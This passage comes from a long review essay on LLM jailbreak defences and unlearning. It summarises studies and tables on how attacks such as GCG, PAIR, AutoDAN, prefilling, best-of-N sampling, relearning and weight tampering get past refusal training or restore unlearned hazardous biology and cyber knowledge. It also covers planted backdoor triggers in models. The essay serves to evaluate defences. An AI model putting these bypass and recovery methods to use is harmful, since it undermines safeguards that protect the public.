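| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
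| Gemma-7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Training against one simulated attack protected models substantially against several real ones, which is good evidence that the attacks have something in common. But the protection was uneven. AutoDAN still worked on Mistral more than a quarter of the time, and on Gemma, ReFAT did no better against templates than ordinary refusal training. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on Llama got it to answer in Italian or in slang, which are very different from the standard English that Yu and colleagues had used to compute the feature.

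*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a defence that simulates the hidden states of a jailbroken model and trains a mechanism to push those states back towards refusal, without starting from known attacks. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

The main evidence for separate mechanisms comes from probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden state as input. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Field and Casper trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed on Gemma-7B, using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. On methods seen in training, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, was right 93% of the time, and a small neural network 87%. On methods left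 out of training, the averages fell to 64% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in the expanded version of *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, repeated the test on five models. Average accuracy on left-out methods was again mostly below 70%, except in a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred better. Perhaps attacks differ most in how they get past safety training, so they differ less inside a model that has had little of it.

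Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. But the probes may have learned a shortcut. On Gemma, the best method succeeded 83% of the time and the median method 4%, so a probe could predict success well by recognising which method a prompt used. This shortcut wouldn't help with a method the probe had never seen, even if all the methods worked in the same way. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures across each training set, but that removes the shortcut only if the balance also holds within each method.

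Kirch and colleagues also argue that the features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. The probes' accuracy on Gemma doesn't support this, since the linear probe did better on both old and new methods. Their better evidence comes from changing the hidden states. Attack success rose from 17% to 74% when they used the neural-network probe to choose the changes, compared with 26% when they used the linear probe. They also acknowledge that universal features might exist that neither kind of probe can find.

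### Paths through an unlearned model

Wang and colleagues studied an unlearned model, which neither set of experiments above did. They examined which parts of a model trained with Eraser successful jailbreaks relied on. To measure each unit's importance, they used the same kind of weight-times-gradient score that Constrained Knowledge Unlearning uses to choose which weights to freeze.

Two prompts can then be compared one layer at a time. Let $A_l$ be the most important units in layer $l$ for a jailbreak, and $B_l$ the most important units for a plain harmful question. Their overlap is the intersection over union:

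$$\text{IoU}_l = \frac{|A_l \cap B_l|}{|A_l \cup B_l|}$$

If two sets of 100 units share 20, the IoU is 20/180, or about 0.11. Identical sets score 1, and two random selections of 5% of a layer's units would score about 0.026.

Wang and colleagues found very little overlap between jailbreaks and plain harmful questions in the middle layers. They then traced how units in one layer contribute to the next, and found that the paths of the two kinds of prompt increasingly converged towards the final layers. On their account, unlearning disables the middle-layer units that plain harmful questions use, but jailbreaks bypass those units and rejoin the harmful path later.

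This would explain why unlearning can block plain questions but not jailbreaks, but the low overlap could have another cause. An unlearned model normally refuses the plain question and answers the successful jailbreak, so different units may matter only because the outcomes differ. Eraser can also change weights throughout the model, so the "erased" units, which are the ones that matter for plain questions, aren't necessarily the ones that unlearning changed most.

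Tests of Wang and colleagues' own defence, which trains on attacks mined from the current model, provide a partial check. They made versions of the defence that changed only some of the model's layers, and attacked each with GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM (which rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks) and a set of prompts called JailBroken. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Layers changed | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | JailBroken | Overall |
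|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10.5 | 36.7 | 4.2 | 23.1 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| Last four | 3.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Middle to last | 0.1 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

Overall, changing later layers worked better, as one would expect if paths converge there. But for the JailBroken prompts, changing early layers gave much better protection than changing the last four. There were only 24 of these prompts, against more than 470 for each of the other attacks, so they barely affect the overall figure. This result suggests that the best layers to change depend on the attack.

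### Do the findings conflict?

Ball and colleagues found their common direction in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues found little overlap. A shared mechanism in late layers and separate ones in earlier layers therefore can't fully explain the difference between their results.

A better explanation is that they measured different things. A hidden state is the sum of contributions from many units, and different units can push it in similar directions. Suppose one jailbreak relies on a unit that adds $(3, 1, 0)$ to the hidden state, and another relies on a different unit that adds $(3, 0, 1)$. The two jailbreaks share no units, so their IoU is 0, but the cosine similarity of their effects is 0.9.

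Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with each other, whereas Wang and colleagues compared them with plain harmful questions. Low overlap between jailbreaks and plain questions doesn't show that jailbreaks differ from one another. Plain questions leave the harm signal strong, so jailbreaks would differ from them even if they all weakened that signal in the same way. The low overlap does suggest that unlearning trained only on plain questions may generalise poorly to jailbreaks.

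Zhang and colleagues' plots fit this mixed picture. In the model's last layer, jailbreak prompts still formed separate clusters, while harmful answers grouped together, so the similarity appeared in the text of the answers. The plotting method, t-SNE, mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the gaps between clusters don't show how different the jailbreaks are. But the plots do suggest that suppressing harmful answers is more likely to transfer across jailbreaks than recognising prompts.

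### Has the model unlearned the answer or just its opening?

Harmful answers also share stock phrases, such as "Here's a plan". If unlearning mainly suppressed these phrases, different jailbreaks would appear to share a mechanism even though most of the dangerous content remained. Results from Zhang and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. For one harmful question absent from training, Safe Unlearning cut the probability of the opening word "Here", initially 0.23, by a factor of roughly 14 billion. The probability of "criminal", a content word in another harmful answer, fell by a factor of only about 12,000.

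The opening of a response can't fully explain why Safe Unlearning works, because prefilling attacks supply the opening and still failed against it. In a sample answer to another held-out question, unlearning also suppressed almost all the specific harmful steps, including some that never appeared in training.

The suppression also depends on context. In reply to a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of "Here" barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. That is good for ordinary users, but it means the model still has to distinguish harmful contexts from harmless ones, and many jailbreaks work by blurring that distinction. This may partly explain why PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, was the most successful attack on Mistral under every unlearning method Zhang and colleagues tested. They attribute PAIR's success to open-ended requests, whose answers have little in common,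 and both explanations could be right.

### A parallel from backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and sets off later with a trigger phrase. Researchers can plant several in one model and remove them one at a time, which makes it easier to study how unlearning one affects the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers made a model switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

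The researchers removed a backdoor by inserting its trigger into ordinary text and training the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone did not suppress it. The fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived when the other kinds were removed.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by how similarly two removals change the model. For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measured the average change $\bar{d}^{(\ell)}$ in its output on text containing a given trigger. The distance between removals $i$ and $j$ is

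$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar{d}_i^{(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

The smaller the distance between the changes made by removing one backdoor and those made by removing another, the less often the second still worked after the first was removed. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models. The second backdoor kept working until the distance fell below something like a threshold, then failed abruptly. If safety unlearning behaves similarly, unlearning one jailbreak might give almost no protection against another that overlaps with it only moderately. The distance measure is crude, though, because it records how much each component changed but not in which direction.

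Unlearning can also spread in unwanted ways. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that making two open models unlearn their refusals on one topic also damaged their alignment on others. Topics whose representations in early layers were similar to those of the unlearned topic were more vulnerable.

Backdoors are an imperfect comparison for jailbreaks. A model that ignores the French trigger can still write French, so removing a backdoor is more like stopping a trigger from working than erasing knowledge. All eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. Jailbreaks vary far more, so unlearning may generalise less well between them.

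## Is the harmful knowledge removed or only hidden?

Most of the unlearning methods that researchers have checked hide harmful knowledge more than they remove it. Researchers usually test this by changing the model slightly, in a way that could hardly teach it anything dangerous, and seeing whether the old answers come back. In the best-known audit, they mostly did. Newer methods resist this much better, and for some kinds of knowledge, keeping the material out of training is a more robust alternative.

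### The 2024 audit

Łucki and colleagues published their audit in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge released alongside RMU. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They treated the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the score reflects whether the model can still distinguish the correct option, even if it would have refused to answer or written nonsense.

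The researchers compared three protected versions of the model: the public RMU model and two they trained on questions that a GPT-4 model had written from WMDP's texts. They trained one of these with NPO plus a retain loss and the other with DPO, which stood in for ordinary safety training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
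| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Changing internal activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

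RMU was the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge at the time, but it did worst on every test except the one on intermediate layers. Most of the tests recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the others. General damage to the model may partly explain this, since NPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point. But DPO lowered it even further, to 49.7%, and the tests still recovered more hazardous knowledge from the DPO model than from the NPO model, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

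The fine-tuning results are hard to explain unless the knowledge was still in the weights. Five hazardous examples raised the RMU model's score by 32.5 points, or roughly 410 more correct answers, and five short texts can't contain the answers to 410 questions. The ten harmless examples are cleaner evidence because they came from WMDP's retain set, which excludes hazardous material by design. The retain set covers general biology, so the examples aren't entirely unrelated, but ten such passages can't teach hundreds of specialist answers. A thousand examples from the same set brought all three models back to their original accuracy. Similarly, Sasaki and colleagues found that 400 everyday instructions revived harmful answers in a model that had supposedly forgotten nearly everything.

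Deleting weights is persuasive evidence of hidden knowledge because it adds no facts to a model. When Łucki and colleagues deleted 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, its accuracy rose to 54.0%, so those weights must have been suppressing knowledge that the rest of the network still held. Changing the model's internal activations restored its accuracy completely without altering any weights. The researchers used the original model to work out that change, but they still reached 54.6% without using it.

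An early version of the DPO model also gave a small example of hidden knowledge. It was trained only on questions in chat format, and it scored 28.7% in that format but 46.8% when the same questions were in plain text. A developer who tested only in chat format would have thought this version was safe. The final version was trained on both formats.

### Does this matter for a hosted model?

Nearly all of these tests need the model's weights, which people who use a model through a chat service don't have. RMU's developers only promised protection against black-box access. Finding the optimised prefix also took white-box access, although anyone could then paste it into a chat window. The prefix also recovered less knowledge than the score suggests. With it, the RMU model picked many more correct options, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

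I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but a hosted model isn't entirely out of reach. 

Some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Łucki and colleagues also cite Doshi and Stickland, who recovered moderate amounts of unlearned knowledge with prompts alone. Attacks on the weights may help a developer predict how well a model will resist untested prompts.

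The two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, removed more of the readable traces of the knowledge from the model's intermediate layers than DPO did, which mainly changed the final output. When Łucki and colleagues read answers directly from these layers, the best layer of the DPO model reached 48.2% accuracy (the paper's text has 56%), compared with 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. But a chat user can't read intermediate layers, so this advantage doesn't directly protect a hosted model.

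Shankar and colleagues name these depths. Behavioural suppression stops a model from expressing something, representation-level attenuation weakens its internal traces, and true forgetting amounts to exact unlearning. They hold that hazardous knowledge requires at least true forgetting. RMU achieved some attenuation, but the fine-tuning results rule out true forgetting. The requirement seems right for a model that anyone can download, but it is probably too strict for a hosted model, because suppression that survives every prompt an attacker has the resources to try would be enough.

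Łucki and colleagues also question whether unlearning has any practical advantage over safety training. Their results support this doubt for attackers who have the model's weights. For attackers who can only send prompts, the ripple-effect experiments suggest that unlearning does have an advantage, since Safe Unlearning stopped many jailbreaks that got past refusal training.

### Why high perplexity isn't proof of removal

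The audit didn't include Safe Unlearning, so it is still unknown how thoroughly the method removes harmful knowledge. The main evidence of removal is the perplexity of harmful answers, which reached about 763,000 in Mistral-7B. But perplexity averages over the tokens of one fixed answer, so a high value shows only that the model is very unlikely to generate that exact text, and the model may still contain the information in it.

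One problem is that perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few very improbable ones can raise it sharply. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a perplexity of 2. If unlearning lowers ten of those probabilities to $10^{-11}$, about as far as the opening word "Here" fell in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, perplexity rises to more than 23, even though the other 90 tokens are as predictable as before. Perplexity would reach 763,000 only if about half the tokens fell that far. That is broad suppression, but it could still spare much of the technical detail.

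A bigger problem is that perplexity covers only one fixed wording. There are many ways to explain how to fold a paper crane, and a model could assign very low probability to the standard instructions but still pick the correct next fold from four options.

RMU shows that a model can give harmful answers a very low probability and still keep the knowledge behind them. An RMU model writes gibberish once it detects hazardous material, so it must give sensible harmful answers a very low probability, yet training on ten harmless examples brought back most of its knowledge. The DPO results suggest the same. DPO with a small $\beta$ produced the highest perplexities that Zhang and colleagues measured, while the DPO model in the audit, trained with $\beta = 0.1$, easily recovered its knowledge. This isn't a direct test, because the two teams used different models and data. A direct test would take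 little compute. Researchers could train the unlearned model briefly on harmless text and measure perplexity again. If it dropped back towards 2, the knowledge had been there all along.

### Methods that resist relearning

Relearning is the recovery of unlearned knowledge through further training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why it is so easy. A model's hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary unlearning mostly moved the hidden states along dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Relearning reversed much less of the movement along minor components.

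They derive an approximate formula for this. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, then $T$ steps of relearning undo a share of the change equal to

$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose an attacker trains for long enough to undo 90% of the change along some dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training undoes only about 2%. By this formula alone, the attacker could catch up by training a hundred times longer. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited training wouldn't reliably rebuild the minor components, because the updates along them tend to cancel out. The whole analysis treats the network as roughly linear, which it isn't.

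Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average hidden state, $v_1$ to $v_{K-1}$ are the top components, and the angle brackets measure how far $h$ extends along each. The loss then has to act on what remains.

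MCU is used on top of other methods. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers to right angles with their original values, much as circuit breakers do with hidden states. They also used CIR, Sondej and Yang's earlier technique, which removes dominant components from each training update. To test relearning, they had the attacker train on 80% of the unlearned material and measured accuracy on the other 20%, which shares as little information as possible with the 80%. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after relearning. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

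| Method | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The full combination is a large improvement on the methods in the 2024 audit. After relearning, its biology score was close to chance, and its MMLU accuracy was 64.7% on the cybersecurity run, compared with 65.1% for the original model. RMU alone reduced MMLU accuracy to 52.8%.

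Most of the improvement comes from CIR, however. Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference. Adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered the cybersecurity score after relearning by 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the scores before and after relearning shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning. MCU's extra 3.3 points on biology were measured on at most about 255 questions, so they could easily be due to chance.

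The explanation has better support than the size of the gain suggests. When Xiao and colleagues removed random or middling components instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning stayed at around 37%. The choice of $K$ also matters, at least for biology, where the score after relearning was 36.7% with $K = 2$, worse than without MCU, but 24% to 26% with every value from 4 to 32. Xiao and colleagues tested no jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that a model that resists relearning also resists jailbreak prompts.

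*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance the weights have moved is a poor guide to resistance. A large change may alter weights that ordinary abilities depend on, which ruins the model without making the forgetting last. The better sign is a change concentrated on weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) revisits NPO on Zephyr-7B, where three passes of relearning raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26% to 51%, and reports that its own method prevents this recovery. The relearning attack trained on samples of the hazardous texts themselves, so some of the 25-point gain may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

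### Keeping the material out of training

A jailbreak cannot draw out a fact that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered data. These models withstood 10,000 steps of training on biothreat-related text. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, within several hundred steps or fewer.

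The filter used a keyword list to flag documents with at least two suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. The strictest version used no classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pre-training data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

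The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no tested defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt. The models were also small, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

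Skills are probably harder to filter out than facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, after removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore took away only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

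The drop was probably so small for two reasons. First, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot kept general coding skills, and a model that understands code very well can find many flaws without having studied attacks. Second, the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the model presumably retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. It is therefore a weaker test of filtering than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch.

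Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open model. By that standard the cuts were enough, since DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on the same test. But K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is still far better at hacking than K3.

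## What do attack success rates show about attacks that were not tried?

An attack success rate (ASR) by itself shows little about attacks outside the test. A rate of 2%, for example, depends on how the tester ran the test as well as on the model. Tests that tamper with the model's weights or activations give some indication of its vulnerability to untried prompts, but they often overestimate that vulnerability and occasionally underestimate it.

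### How an ASR is made

An ASR has four ingredients: a set of harmful questions, an attack, a number of attempts per question, and a judge. If a tester allows $K$ attempts at each of $n$ questions, the usual formula is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge flags at least one of the } K \text{ replies to question } i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With one attempt per question, this is the share of attempts that succeed. With more, it is the share of questions that fall at least once, which can be much higher.

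An attack success rate depends on the questions used, and some questions labelled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a benchmark of 160 questions. Models had answered 31% to 52% of them when asked without a jailbreak. One question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten questions about political activities, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was supposed to test.

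Most attacks also have settings, and papers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then asks the question in it. Across 36 settings, the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 2.7% and the best was 17%, but 43% of the questions fell to at least one setting. All three figures are correct, and a defender who saw only the first would badly underestimate the attack. (Part of the rise to 43% may come simply from making 36 attempts.)

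One attack can look stronger than another because it was given more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, the suffix search. The new method had 392 attempts per question, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies per question from Llama-2-7B at a very high temperature, without any jailbreak, and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

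That temperature was unusual, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a common default setting. Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers when they sent each of 50 plain requests once. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer according to their strictest judge, and about 42% did according to an informal check by hand.

### What judge errors do to a low rate

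Let $s$ be the true success rate for single attempts, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot s + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. If the true attack success rate is 2%, the measured rate will be about 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the apparent successes will be mistakes. The same judge would distort a true rate of 80% much less, proportionally. Judge error therefore matters most for well-defended models, because nearly all their replies are safe.

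Judge errors can also make a model look safer than it is. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of harmful answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share that a judge missed. A defence that changes how a model writes might therefore lower its ASR partly by making the judge miss more harmful answers.

Many of the results on Safe Unlearning rely on the HarmBench classifier, whose developers reported an accuracy of about 94.5%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) measured 88.3% on 400 human-labelled replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges, including this one, did only slightly better than chance on average. But its test set consisted of replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, human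 labellers considered only about 22% of the replies in the test set harmful (the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups). Attacks that sample thousands of replies and keep the one a judge scores highest are especially good at finding harmless replies that the judge flags as harmful.

### An average, a zero and a small chance

Even with a perfect judge, three common kinds of result are easy to misread.

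A low average attack success rate (ASR) can include an attack that succeeds much more often. For Safe Unlearning on Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues measured a mean ASR of 6.3% on held-out questions over six conditions (no attack and five kinds of attack), but PAIR alone reached 26%. Leaving out PAIR would have lowered the mean to 2.3% without any change to the model. An attacker has no reason to choose attacks at random, so 26% is closer than the mean to what a defender should plan for.

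A rate of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. Prefilling failed on all 100 questions in that experiment. If an attack has a true success rate $p$, the chance that it fails on 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. The limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ trials, and getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions.

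That limit applies only to new questions under the same attack. For a new attack, the relevant sample is the five attacks, not the 100 questions. If a sixth attack were drawn at random from the same pool as those five, it would have a one in six chance of being the strongest of the six. The real chance is probably higher, because people who design new attacks are trying to beat the old ones.

Finally, small chances add up. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

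$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

This calculation applies to a single question. An ASR of 1% is an average over many questions, and it might mean that the attack always succeeds on one question in 100 and never on the others. In that case, 50 attempts at each question would still give an ASR of 1%.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates vary between questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The expected ASR after $N$ attempts is then

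$$\text{ASR}_N = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 9.9$, the average rate for one attempt is again 1%, but 50 attempts give about 17%. For independent attempts, 39% is therefore the most that an average of 1% can become. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per question to predict the ASR after 1,000, and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the prompt was at first less successful than a more sophisticated attack, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Their method is useful for predicting how often an attack would succeed with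 more attempts, but it assumes that the attack and the kind of questions stay the same.

### Why a fixed set of old attacks flatters a defence

Developers know the old attacks and can tune a defence until those particular attacks fail, sometimes without meaning to. Saved prompts that were optimised against a different model may also stop working after almost any further training, even if the training doesn't make the model harder to attack. Real attackers can wait until the defence exists and then look for its weak points, which is how Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 published defences they tested.

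Even changing from one standard attack to another can reverse a conclusion. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares several safeguards under two attack families, a genetic search and a search driven by a language model. The genetic search got past a guard in 3% of attempts and past a prompt that primes the model to refuse in 75%. For the language-model search, the rates were about 19% for the guard and 7% for the prompt. A tester who had used only the genetic search would have chosen the guard as clearly better, although its result depended most on the choice of attack. The language-model search made a median of 24 tries per question, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so its greater success against the guard can't be due to more tries.

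Keeping a benchmark's attacks secret is a partial remedy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) aims to include at least one attack from each of eight categories and does not disclose which attacks it uses. This makes it harder for developers to tune against the test, but the attacks come from published work, so the benchmark can't include attacks invented later to beat a particular defence.

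### Can tampering with a model predict new attacks?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested language models under harsher conditions than the models would normally face, as engineers do with structures. If small changes to a model's weights or activations can't bring back a harmful ability, an unfamiliar prompt probably can't either.

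They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one public model, which made 65 models in total. RMU and circuit breakers were among the methods. The others were:

- GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss.
- RMU + LAT, which adds simulated attacks on the hidden states during training.
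- RepNoise, which makes the hidden states for harmful text resemble random noise.
- ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject.
- TAR, which trains against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes the model.
- PB&J, which removes directions in the activations that matter for the forget set.

They then tried 11 attacks on each model. Five used prompts: GCG, two other automated searches, a version of PAIR and a prompt written by hand. None of the models had been trained against these five, so Che and colleagues treated them as stand-ins for future attacks. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, one fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either through small added matrices or by changing all the weights.

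The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that the best version from each method answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%. The unlearning score is higher when a model forgets more and loses less general ability, and the ideal score is 1.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
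| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Only TAR resisted tampering well, and it had ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Tampering recovered most of the knowledge lost under the other methods. A single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

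Tampering helped to predict how well the prompt attacks worked. Models that recovered more knowledge when Che and colleagues disturbed their activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned them on harmless text also tended to recover more under the prompt attacks. The better of two forms of fine-tuning on biology did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it gave something closer to an upper limit on what prompt attacks could recover.

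A stricter test used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the authors affiliated with the institute knew. The correlations were weaker, though deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still had some predictive value. Fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

These results are encouraging, but the upper limit is very loose. With circuit breakers, the best prompt attack recovered 2 points and tampering recovered 40. For a model that anyone can download, the 40 points matter most. For a hosted model, a 40-point limit is compatible with either excellent or poor resistance to prompt attacks. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, since most are successive versions from the same eight training runs and all come from one original model.

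Che and colleagues used sets of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. Including tampering did not improve predictions of the average result. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so one familiar prompt attack is a fairly good guide to another. A new kind of attack might not follow this pattern.

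A smaller experiment gave weak evidence of this, using nine models that developers had mostly trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of them. However, tampering generally did not beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering's success correlated with Cascade's, but it can't be treated as an upper limit because a stronger attack can exceed it.

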